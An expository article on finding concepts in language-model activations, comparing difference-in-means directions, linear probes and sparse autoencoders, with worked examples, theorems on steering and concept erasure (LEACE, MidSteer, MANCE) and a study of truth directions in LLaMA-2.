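# Difference in means and sparse autoencoders: labelled and unlabelled ways to find concepts in language models

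## Two ways to find a concept inside a language model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns in those numbers stand for which concepts. One common method, the difference in means, starts with a chosen concept and two sets of texts, one that contains the concept and one that does not. Researchers average the model's numbers over each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction for the concept. Another common method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller neural network that learns thousands of directions from ordinary, unsorted text. Researchers then work out what each direction might mean. The difference in means takes very little computation, so it has become a standard baseline for sparse autoencoders.

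### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carry one vector per token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. The model gives each token a starting vector. Each layer then applies an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each reads the current vector and adds its output to it. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer, which in most work on this subject is the residual stream at that point.

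There is little reason to expect each number in the vector to have a meaning of its own. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the residual stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Neurons, the single units inside an MLP, are a more natural place to look for concepts, but they tend to mix topics. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

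So researchers look for directions instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, the more a passage has to do with baseball, the further its activations lie along the baseball direction. Superposition is the related idea that a model could represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. The concepts then interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable because only a few of them are present in any one passage. Both ideas are open to dispute. Bricken and colleagues recount that one group found an apparent counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, a network whose features did not seem to be directions, but a second group then found a way to interpret the features as directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in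 *Steering LLMs?*, still describe the hypothesis as somewhat contested.

### The difference in means

To find a direction for baseball, a researcher collects texts about baseball (the positive examples) and texts about other things (the negative examples), runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer. The difference in means, or DiffMean, is then

w = (1/n⁺) Σ h⁺ − (1/n⁻) Σ h⁻

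where the h⁺ are the n⁺ activations from positive examples and the h⁻ are the n⁻ activations from negative ones. Some researchers work with matched pairs of texts; *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) defines its vector as the average of the differences within each pair. That gives the same vector, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

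The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common on average and leaves their differences. These can include unintended differences, called confounds. For example, if all the baseball texts come from American newspapers and all the others from British novels, w will point partly towards American journalism.

The same vector does two jobs. Detection means telling from activations whether a text contains the concept, and for this one takes the dot product h · w, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Steering means changing the activations while the model generates text, so that the output expresses the concept more or less. For this one adds the vector:

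h′ = h + αw

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for both jobs, first scales w to length one. It then sets α to the largest activation recorded for the concept times a steering factor, which is tuned for each concept. Researchers differ in where they add the vector. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) computes a separate vector for each layer and adds it at every token position.

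Suppose the activations have only two dimensions. The positive activations are (4, 5) and (6, 7), and the negative ones are (1, 3) and (3, 1). Their means are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so w = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing w by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). The positive examples now score 6.4 and 9.2, and the negative ones 3.0 and 2.6. A new activation, (4, 4), scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6. The two groups have average scores of 7.8 and 2.8, so a detector with its threshold at the midpoint, 5.3, would narrowly classify the new text as positive. Steering the negative example (1, 3) towards the concept with α = 5 adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to it, giving (4, 7), which scores 8.0. Using α = −5 would instead move the activation away from the concept.

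### Linear probes

A linear probe also scores an activation by its dot product with a vector, but the vector comes from training. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts each score into a probability between 0 and 1, compares the probability with the example's label, and adjusts the vector repeatedly to make the errors as small as possible. Training therefore searches for the vector that best separates the labelled examples, whereas the difference in means requires no search.

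The direction that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it need not be the direction that best represents the concept, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain in *The Geometry of Truth*. In a made-up example, suppose the concept shifts activations along the horizontal axis, to (2, 0) when it is present and to (−2, 0) when it is absent. Suppose also that formal writing adds (3, 3) to any activation and informal writing subtracts (3, 3), and that each group has one formal and one informal text. The positive activations are then (5, 3) and (−1, −3), and the negative ones are (1, 3) and (−5, −3). The difference in means is (4, 0), which lies exactly along the concept's axis. It makes mistakes as a detector, however, because when scaled to length one it gives the informal positive text a score of −1 and the formal negative text a score of 1. Logistic regression moves towards the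 direction (1, −1), along which formality cancels out, so every positive text scores 2 and every negative text scores −2. This probe separates the groups perfectly, but its vector lies 45 degrees from the concept's axis. Steering with it would also change the second coordinate, which the concept does not affect. Proofs make this case for the difference in means exact under stated conditions.

### Sparse autoencoders

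An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here the input is an activation x from the language model, and the network handles it in two steps:

z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset to get one number for each unit in the dictionary. These units are called latents (or "features" in many papers), and there are usually several times more of them than the activation has dimensions. The activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, use JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a threshold learned for each latent. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own direction in activation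 space, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then adds the results and another offset to get the reconstruction x̂.

Training minimises a sum of two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the original activation and its copy. The penalty grows with the activity of the latents, and λ sets the trade-off between an accurate copy and a sparse code. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use the sum of the latents' values as the penalty, and so do Bricken and colleagues. Gemma Scope uses the number of active latents.

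The penalty helps determine which directions the network learns. For example, a toy dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) perfectly, either as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both have the same reconstruction loss, but the latents' values sum to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours using the single latent. If activations like (3, 4) are frequent, keeping a direction for them lowers the total penalty, so the network can learn that direction without labels. The decoder directions must have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the network could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer.

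The dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from an MLP with only 512 neurons, and examined one with 4,096 latents in detail. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) studied autoencoders in which fewer than 60 latents are active at a time.

Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, which serve different purposes. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest thinking of a sparse autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels. On that view, the encoder direction detects the concept, but like any probe it may tilt away from the concept's direction to avoid interference, so they think the decoder direction better represents what the latent stands for. Wu and colleagues use the encoder vector for detection and the decoder vector for steering,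 adding it to the activation as with the difference in means. Jørgensen and Hansen instead steer by setting the latent to a chosen value, decoding, and adding back the part of the original activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

The contents of a dictionary don't always match the concepts a person would list. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responds only to some apostrophes, while others in the same dictionary respond to the apostrophes in "I'll" and in "don't". Some latents hardly respond to anything. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 latents. With stretches of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of latents per layer never became active. The share fell to 5% with stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training.

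### How a latent gets its description

A new latent is identified only by a number. Nobody can read through the evidence for a hundred thousand latents, so researchers have a language model write a short text about each one, called its automatic description. The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2.

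Paulo and colleagues adapted it for latents. They run the autoencoder over a large sample of text and pick 40 passages of 32 tokens in which a latent is active. They mark the tokens that activate it, note how strongly, and prompt Llama 3.1 70B to describe what the passages have in common. A million descriptions cost about $200. Using only the strongest examples tends to produce a specific description that misses the weaker cases, while using examples spread evenly over all strengths can produce one too vague to be useful. To check a description, they give it to a language model along with new passages and have the model predict which ones activate the latent.

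The descriptions vary in quality. Cunningham and colleagues printed the first five from one of their dictionaries, in arbitrary order, and scored each by how well the activity a model predicted from the description correlated with the latent's real activity. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, the description of a latent for the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description.

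These descriptions are also based on inputs. They summarise the texts in which a latent is active, which may differ from what it makes the model write. Paulo and colleagues mention a latent that causes Gemma 2 9B to produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the passages that activate it. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports the opposite problem. Latents labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of their strongest passages instead produced, when steered, a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another. The results for neurons are even worse. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates and little or no causal effect even for the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence.

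### Two tests, correlation and cause

The usual measure for detection is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, so it needs no threshold. In the formality example, the difference in means gave the positive texts 5 and −1 and the negative texts 1 and −5. The positive text scores higher in three of the four possible positive–negative pairs (the exception is −1 against 1), so the AUROC is 0.75. With the probe, the positive text scores higher in all four, so its AUROC is 1, which is the maximum; guessing gives 0.5.

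A high AUROC shows that a direction correlates with a concept, but not that the model uses the direction. Steering tests for a causal effect by changing the activation while keeping the prompt the same, then observing the output. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore value it as a check on what a latent means, since a description can reflect a chance pattern in the dataset it came from. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model records that a text is in French in two separate directions, and its later layers use only one of them. A detector built on the other would be flawless, but steering along it would do nothing. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latents that classified best, detection improved but steering got slightly worse.

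### Where the methods came from

The labelled approach is much older. In 1936 the statistician Ronald Fisher published the linear discriminant, which takes the difference between two group means and corrects it for the way measurements vary together within the groups. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, applied labelled directions to image networks. For the concept "striped", a user gathers photos of striped things and random photos, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the vector at right angles to the boundary as the concept activation vector. The share of zebra photos whose "zebra" score rises with a small step along this vector measures how much stripes affect the network's zebra score. Since even a random set of photos yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times,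 and kept only concepts with consistent results. They also found confounds, such as a "CEO" vector that ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes.

Marks and Tegmark studied plain subtraction of the means in language models, which they called mass-mean probing, and credited Li and colleagues with an earlier version used for steering. To detect a concept in data like the training data, they added a correction for how the activations vary within each group, which turns the method back into Fisher's discriminant. In the formality example, this correction would tilt the vector much as logistic regression does.

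Sparse autoencoders descend from sparse dictionary learning, a 1990s technique that represents data as combinations of a few elements from a large set. *Position* (2025) traces them to image research from around 2011, in which the latents detected features such as edges. Their use on language models took off in autumn 2023, with papers by Cunningham and colleagues in September and Bricken and colleagues in October, and other groups soon scaled the method up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues compared their latents with single coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis and independent component analysis, none of which uses labels either. The latents' automatic descriptions scored clearly higher in early layers but barely higher in the last one.

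It is less clear how sparse autoencoders should compare with a method that uses labels. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) argues that a direction built from a few well-chosen latents should carry less unrelated material than a difference in means, which keeps every average difference between two sets of texts. However, Beaglehole and colleagues see isolating a particular concept of interest as the main challenge for unsupervised methods, and Jørgensen and Hansen caution that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may lack some of the model's concepts. *Position* recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody knew to look for, which a difference in means cannot do because it needs labelled texts. The two methods compete on concepts that people can already name, where the question is whether a dictionary learned without labels contains directions as good as those found with labels.

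## What the mathematics says a difference in means recovers

A later layer of a model may use an activation to compute something like how much a text is about baseball, but a researcher can't see how. The researcher has only activations and labels, and the labels may be noisy or follow a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. Soon after Marks and Tegmark steered models by adding a difference in means, Nora Belrose addressed this problem in a post for EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. Belrose proved that the difference in means is, in a worst-case sense, the safest direction to push an activation along.

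The proof supposes that the model reads the concept with a linear score,

η(x) = β · x + α

where x is the activation, β is a vector that nobody knows and α is an offset. In the same notation, the difference in means is

δ = E[x | Z = 1] − E[x | Z = 0]

where Z is the label, 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, and E stands for the average over every text of that kind. A vector w computed from a finite sample only estimates δ, and the proofs leave aside the error that comes from having few labels.

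A loss function penalises a score according to how badly it fits the text's label. Belrose requires the loss to be convex, which means that giving several texts with the same label their average score never raises their average penalty. The loss must also be monotonic, which means that a higher score never increases the penalty on a positive text or reduces it on a negative one. The loss that logistic regression minimises has both properties. Belrose calls a linear predictor admissible if its average loss is lower than that of the best constant predictor, which ignores the activation and gives every text the same score.

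### Three theorems about the sign of an effect

Every admissible predictor satisfies β · δ > 0. Since β · δ is the average score of the positive texts minus that of the negative texts, the theorem means that a useful linear predictor must score positive texts higher on average. If the positive texts instead scored no higher on average, replacing each score with its class average would not raise the loss, because the loss is convex. Moving both class averages to the overall average would then leave positive texts with the same or a higher score and negative texts with the same or a lower one, so again the loss would not rise. But every text would now have the same score, so a constant would do at least as well as the original predictor, which therefore would not be admissible.

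The converse also holds if β can be rescaled. If β · δ > 0, some positive multiple of β, with a suitable offset, has a lower loss than every constant prediction. In logistic regression, for example, adding a tiny positive multiple c of β · x to the best constant lowers the loss at the rate p(1 − p) β · δ per unit of c, where p is the share of positive texts. Together, the two theorems show that this very weak assumption implies only that β lies in the half of the space on δ's side. In the formality example, the inner product of δ = (4, 0) and the probe's direction (1, −1) is 4, so the probe's direction lies in the correct half.

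The last theorem concerns steering. Adding a step of size a along a direction u of length one changes the model's reading by a(u · β). Anyone who knew β would step along β itself, since that gives the largest change for a given step. Belrose instead looks for the direction whose worst result, over all admissible predictors, is as good as possible:

maximise over u: the lowest value of u · β among all admissible η

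The solution is u = δ/‖δ‖, the difference in means scaled to length one. To see why, we can split β into a part along δ and a part at right angles to it. The part along δ must point the same way as δ, but the labels don't restrict the direction of the other part, so any step at right angles to δ could help or hurt.

Suppose δ = (1, 0) and the model reads the concept with β = (1, −3), which is admissible because β · δ = 1. A step of length one along δ raises the reading by 1, but a step of the same length along (0.8, 0.6) changes it by 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. For any direction other than δ, there is an admissible β for which a step in that direction lowers the reading.

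### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect, not its size. With δ = (1, 0) and β = (0.01, 3), a step of length one along δ raises the reading by only 0.01, whereas the same length of step along β raises it by about 3. The effect of a step along δ can even be arbitrarily close to zero, because convexity keeps an admissible predictor admissible when it is shrunk towards the best constant. The difference in means is still the best choice for the worst case, since a step in any other direction could lower the reading. A researcher with evidence about β beyond the labels, for instance from steering experiments, could reasonably choose another direction.

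EleutherAI's post counts an edit as successful if it moves η in the intended direction, but this may not change the model's output. The layers after the edit aren't linear, and a large edit can move an activation to a region where a linear score no longer describes what those layers do. If no linear score approximates how the model uses the concept, the theorems don't apply.

On the other hand, the proof requires only that the model's own reading predict the labels somewhat better than a constant would. This is useful when a model stores the same information twice. In the earlier example of a model that records French in two directions but uses only one, the average activation of French texts differs from that of other texts along both directions. δ therefore has a component along the direction the model uses, and steering along δ has some effect.

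Theorem 1 applies to every linear reading that predicts the labels, including readings of other concepts. The proof that δ moves the intended concept in the right direction therefore also shows that it moves the confounds. In the earlier example, where the baseball texts came only from American newspapers, a reading of "American journalism" also predicts the label, so pushing along δ raises that reading too.

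### A direction that detects and a direction that describes

Fisher's linear discriminant, introduced earlier as Marks and Tegmark's corrected version of the method, replaces δ with Σ⁻¹δ. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together within a class, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. If both classes have normally distributed activations with the same covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹δ is the best possible linear detector. But the formality example showed that the best detector can point away from the concept. An example with correlated noise illustrates the tradeoff between the two directions numerically.

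Suppose two classes of equal size have means (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), so that δ = (1, 0) and the concept has no effect on the second coordinate. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Scoring texts along δ uses only the first coordinate, where the class means are one standard deviation apart. For normally distributed scores, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the gap between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Here d = 1, so the AUROC is 0.76.

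The discriminant Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, −0.8), so its score is the first coordinate minus 0.8 times the second. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting it cancels much of that noise. The class means remain 1 apart while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, so d rises to 1.67 and AUROC to 0.88.

Steering gives the opposite ranking. Adding δ to every negative activation moves the negative mean (−0.5, 0) to the positive mean (0.5, 0), and since the two classes have the same spread, it moves the whole negative cloud onto the positive one. No multiple of (1, −0.8) does this. Adding (1, −0.8) moves the negative mean to (0.5, −0.8), which has the wrong second coordinate. That point is also unusual in a population where the two coordinates rise and fall together.

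Neuroscientists met the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and wanted to know which brain areas were involved. The standard treatment is *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014). It distinguishes backward models, which recover a signal from the measurements, from forward models, which describe how the signal shows up in the measurements. Reading a backward model's weights as a map of the signal can be misleading. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an extreme example. Suppose one brain connection measures a behaviour minus some noise, and another measures only the noise. A model that gives each connection a weight of 1 predicts the behaviour perfectly, although the second connection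 has nothing to do with the behaviour.

Haufe and colleagues provided a way to convert a classifier into its corresponding forward model. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives the formula as a = Σw, which multiplies the classifier's weights w by the covariance matrix of the measurements Σ. Applying this to Fisher's discriminant gives ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ. In the example, multiplying (1, −0.8) by the covariance matrix within the classes gives (0.36, 0), which lies along δ. The difference in means is therefore the forward model that corresponds to Fisher's discriminant, and researchers who have only the discriminant can use this covariance matrix to recover the difference in means up to a scale factor.

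This does not show that δ must be the better steering vector. β is proportional to (1, −0.8), so if the model itself uses the optimal detector to read the concept, a unit step along β raises the reading by 1.28, compared with 1 for a unit step along δ. The argument for δ is that it reproduces the average change that accompanies the concept in real text and leaves other coordinates unchanged. Whether δ steers better than a probe's vector is therefore partly an empirical question.

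Detecting with δ may also have an advantage. EleutherAI's post notes that detectors built on the difference in means had proved especially robust when the test texts differed from the training texts, and leaves the explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that correlations between coordinates change in new texts. If the correlation in the example disappears, the second coordinate no longer carries information about the noise in the first, and subtracting it only adds noise. The discriminant's AUROC then falls from 0.88 to 0.71, while that of δ remains at 0.76.

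### Removing a concept completely

A stricter way to test what δ contains is to remove it and see what a classifier can still find. For linear classifiers, *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that δ is zero, meaning the two classes have the same mean activation, if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, whichever convex loss is used.

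The sufficiency proof uses the averaging step from Belrose's first theorem. A linear predictor's loss is at least what it would be if every activation sat at its class mean, and when the class means are equal, the predictor's output at those means is constant. Necessity follows from the rate at which the loss falls. If δ isn't zero, setting β = δ makes β · δ positive, so a small positive multiple of β beats the best constant. A second EleutherAI post shows that, for a label with two values, the covariance between activation and label equals p(1 − p)δ, so the class means are equal exactly when the activation has no linear correlation with the label.

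This result doesn't contradict the discriminant example, where a coordinate with no mean difference improved detection. That coordinate helped by reducing noise in the signal along δ, and when the class means are equal there is no such signal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a technical exception. AUROC counts correctly ranked pairs and isn't a convex loss, so a linear score can have equal class means and an AUROC above 0.5. For example, suppose the positive texts score 1, 1 and −2, and the negative texts all score 0. Both means are 0, but the positive text scores higher in two thirds of the pairs. Logistic regression trained to its optimum on such data would still return a constant, with an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

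Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [(Σ⁻¹δ) · (x − μ) / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)] δ

where μ is the mean of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. (Using the covariance within each class instead would give a discriminant pointing the same way.) The formula has a separate job for each of the two directions. It uses Σ⁻¹δ to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along δ.

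In the running example, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0.8x₂, x₂). It replaces the first coordinate with the best linear guess from the second, which preserves what the two coordinates share. The simpler edit, an orthogonal projection, sets the first coordinate to zero. Both edits make the class means equal, but the average squared change to the activations is 1.25 for the projection and only 0.61 for LEACE. EleutherAI's second post shows that an even smaller change is enough if the researcher knows the label of every text at the time of the edit. Adding δ/2 to each negative activation and subtracting δ/2 from each positive one gives a squared change of 0.25. According to the post, this shift can backfire because it depends on the label and so leaves traces of the label in the data. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the shifted data often extracted the concept better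 than networks trained on the original data.

The correction for covariance also matters in real models. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting text. This took several directions per layer because part of speech has many values. LLaMA 7B's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with a method that removes the same kind of information without adjusting for correlations between features. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. The method without this adjustment would have led the researchers to overestimate how much the model depends on part of speech.

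In a smaller test on BERT, an older language model, Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. This damaged the model's predictions most at layer 11, although linear probes for part of speech had worked best at earlier layers, so the layer where a concept is easiest to detect may not be the one where removing it does the most damage.

### From erasing to steering

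Erasing a concept brings two classes to a common mean, which differs from moving texts into a chosen class, as *Representation Surgery* (2024) emphasises. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, connected the two tasks. They started from a common steering operation, which deletes an activation's component along the difference in means:

h′ = h − (h · s)s

where s is δ scaled to length one. This is the orthogonal projection from the running example. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that it coincides with LEACE when the activations have a mean of zero, a variance of one in every direction and no correlations. The correlation of 0.8 in the example violates the last condition, and for that reason the projection changed more than it needed to.

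The result applies to deletion but not to the plain addition h′ = h + αw. Adding the same vector to every activation moves both class means by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Addition can make every output more baseball-like, but it doesn't erase the difference between texts about baseball and other texts.

Gaintseva and colleagues then studied replacing one concept with another. Subtracting twice the component along s, instead of once, reflects an activation across the plane perpendicular to s. With a correction for covariance, which gives a method they call LEACE-Switch, this is the smallest linear edit (with an offset) that reverses the correlation between activation and label. But a reflection swaps the two concepts in both directions. In an image generator, an edit meant to turn horses into motorcycles also turned motorcycles into horses. Their own method,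 MidSteer, uses a one-way condition instead. It finds the smallest edit that makes the edited activations correlate with the source concept exactly as the original activations correlated with the target. On prompts for motorcycles, a score for how well the image matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53 with either reflection, but stayed at 70.7 with MidSteer.

They also tried to switch Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity to helpfulness. A classifier rated the unsteered model's toxicity on harmful prompts at 0.371. At the highest strength in their main comparison, the uncorrected difference in means left toxicity at 0.380, while the score for preserving four unrelated concepts dropped from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. LEACE-Switch reduced toxicity to 0.346 and MidSteer to 0.281, both with the unrelated concepts intact. This suggests that some of the side effects of plain steering come from ignoring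 covariance, though MidSteer also has a different goal from a reflection, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. Gaintseva and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix from 50,000 samples and the part that depends on the concept labels from 1,000. The 50,000 samples need no concept labels, but they make the method take more computation than subtracting two averages.

### When the labels carry a confound

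All these theorems take the labels as given, and δ is only as good as the contrast that the labels define. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation and an unrelated property, such as coming from an American newspaper, adds (0, 2). If that property occurs in 90% of the positive texts and 10% of the negative ones, the class means differ by all of the concept's vector and by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of the confound's vector:

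δ = (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 2) = (1, 1.6)

The cosine of the angle between δ and the concept's direction is 0.53; it would be 1 if the two pointed the same way. More texts from the same sources would reduce the sampling error but leave this angle unchanged.

A detector built on this δ performs much worse when the confound is equally common in both classes. If nothing else varies, texts with both properties score 4.2, texts with only the confound 3.2, texts with only the concept 1 and texts with neither 0. The AUROC is 0.99 on data with the same 90/10 imbalance, but 0.75 on data without it, because a newspaper article that isn't about baseball scores higher than a baseball text from elsewhere. In steering, each addition of δ increases the confound's coordinate by 1.6 and the concept's by only 1.

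An imbalance of this size is realistic. He and colleagues studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, in which 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the images without one. A difference in means for "chest tube" in those images would therefore include 0.77 of whatever vector a collapsed lung adds, if the two effects add up. He and colleagues split the covariance between activation and label, which is δ times a constant, into a part found among samples with the same value of the other property and a part that arises because the two properties occur together. The same algebra applies to any activations, not only those from images. In the newspaper example, δ = (1, 1.6) splits into (0.36, 0) and (0.64, 1.6). The first part points exactly along the concept, and the second part contains all of the contamination.

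Comparing texts from the same source removes the confound. Subtracting the mean of negative newspaper texts from the mean of positive newspaper texts gives (1, 2) − (0, 2) = (1, 0), the concept's own direction, and the same comparison among texts from other sources gives the same result. Using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept also removes the confound. But the researcher has to know about a confound to label it or to control it when writing the texts, and a confound that nobody has thought of stays in δ.

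Contamination also means that removing δ may fail to remove the concept. Deleting the direction (1, 1.6) leaves a single coordinate, on which texts with both properties score −0.4, texts with only the concept 1.6, texts with only the confound −2 and texts with neither 0. The overall class means are now both −0.2, so LEACE's guarantee holds. Yet the concept still raises the score by 1.6 among newspaper texts and among all the others, so a classifier given each text's source can detect the concept perfectly.

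He and colleagues found this kind of leftover when they tested 85 pairs of facial attributes on four image models. After LEACE, attributes remained detectable within groups in every model. They also proved that linear methods cannot avoid this conflict. When two properties occur together more or less often than chance, no edit can equalise the concept's means both overall and within each group without also destroying the linear signal of the other property.

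### When the class means coincide

Difference in means can also fail in the opposite way, by missing a concept that the activations encode. Suppose the concept is "expresses a strong opinion" and the activations vary along an axis from disapproval to approval. Enthusiastic and scathing reviews lie at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and mildly positive and mildly negative ones at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The strong and mild classes both have a mean of (0, 0), so δ is zero. The LEACE result implies that no linear predictor can beat a constant here, and Belrose's theorems don't apply because no admissible predictor exists. But squaring the first coordinate gives 9 for every strong opinion and 1 for every mild one, which separates the classes perfectly.

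The latents of a sparse autoencoder can express such a concept because their thresholds make them nonlinear. One latent could activate only for strong approval and another only for strong disapproval, so a review would express a strong opinion if either was active. A researcher would still have to notice that the two latents together represent one concept, and training may not produce them.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) found evidence that real activations contain this kind of information. They took activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and tried to erase three concepts: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a short biography, and the safety of a response. After each erasure, they trained a new nonlinear probe, a small two-layer neural network, and compared its accuracy with a baseline of always guessing the more common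 class. After LEACE, the probe still beat the baseline by an average of 18 to 19 percentage points across the 39 combinations of model and concept, and it fell to the baseline in only 5 of them.

About half of the leftover came from differences in spread. Avitan and colleagues added a step that finds the directions in which the two classes' covariance matrices differ most and removes two of them, which cut the probe's advantage to about 9 points. The remainder must involve subtler differences between the classes, or differences in spread along other directions. Results varied widely by concept. Linear methods were enough to erase sycophancy, while gender was the hardest to remove without damaging information about the person's profession, with which it strongly correlates.

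Removing the rest took an iterative method, MANCE, which trains a nonlinear probe and works out how to change each activation to weaken the probe's prediction. It applies only the part of that change that follows the way natural activations vary nearby. It repeats these steps many times, retraining the probe at intervals. Combined with LEACE and the step for covariances, MANCE brought the average advantage of a new probe to zero in 37 of the 39 combinations while lowering accuracy by at most 3 points on a second concept that the edit was supposed to preserve. A version without the restriction to natural variation met the same 3-point limit in only 30 combinations and left an average advantage of about 10 points.

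These figures measure what a probe can extract, and the language model may not use that information. A nonlinear probe's success after LEACE shows that the activations contain information about gender or safety that δ doesn't capture, but it doesn't show that steering along δ misses anything the model relies on. Even where a two-layer network does no better than guessing, a stronger probe might recover the information.

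Proving complete erasure requires stronger assumptions. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder whose code should contain no information about the concept, and they give the decoder the concept label separately. They prove that if the code is statistically independent of the concept and the decoder still rebuilds every activation perfectly, then the code contains everything except the concept, and no probe, linear or nonlinear, can recover the concept from it. Giving the decoder a different label then steers the activation. Ordinary training may not reach this ideal, and the theorem assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. Baseball texts that come mostly from American newspapers violate that assumption, so confounds affect nonlinear methods too.

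## Studies of one concept at a time: truth, sentiment and character traits

The proofs do not establish whether a difference in means steers a real model better than a probe's vector does. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared the two on one concept, the truth of short factual statements, in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Later researchers have reused their datasets and questioned how far their conclusions extend.

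### Truth in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark generated most of their statements from templates, so the statements within a dataset share a topic and sentence form and differ mainly in whether they are true. One dataset places cities in countries ("The city of Baghdad is in China"), another translates Spanish words, and a third compares numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four"). They also guarded against confounds, for example by drawing the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that sentences ending in "China" would not be true unusually often.

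Probability is a harder confound to remove, because true statements are often more predictable than false ones. Among the city statements, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. For negated city statements, the correlation is −0.63. The model rates "France" as the most likely country to complete "The city of Paris is not in", for example, which would make the statement false. Marks and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on text without factual content that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes did worse than chance on some of the true/false datasets, especially those where true statements are less probable than false ones, so the models must represent something about truth besides probability.

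To choose activations for the probes, they ran the model on the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from the same sentence about Toronto. Some of the replacements that pushed the model towards answering "TRUE" were at the end of the statement, including at the full stop. The probes for the 13B model therefore used the layer 15 activation at the full stop.

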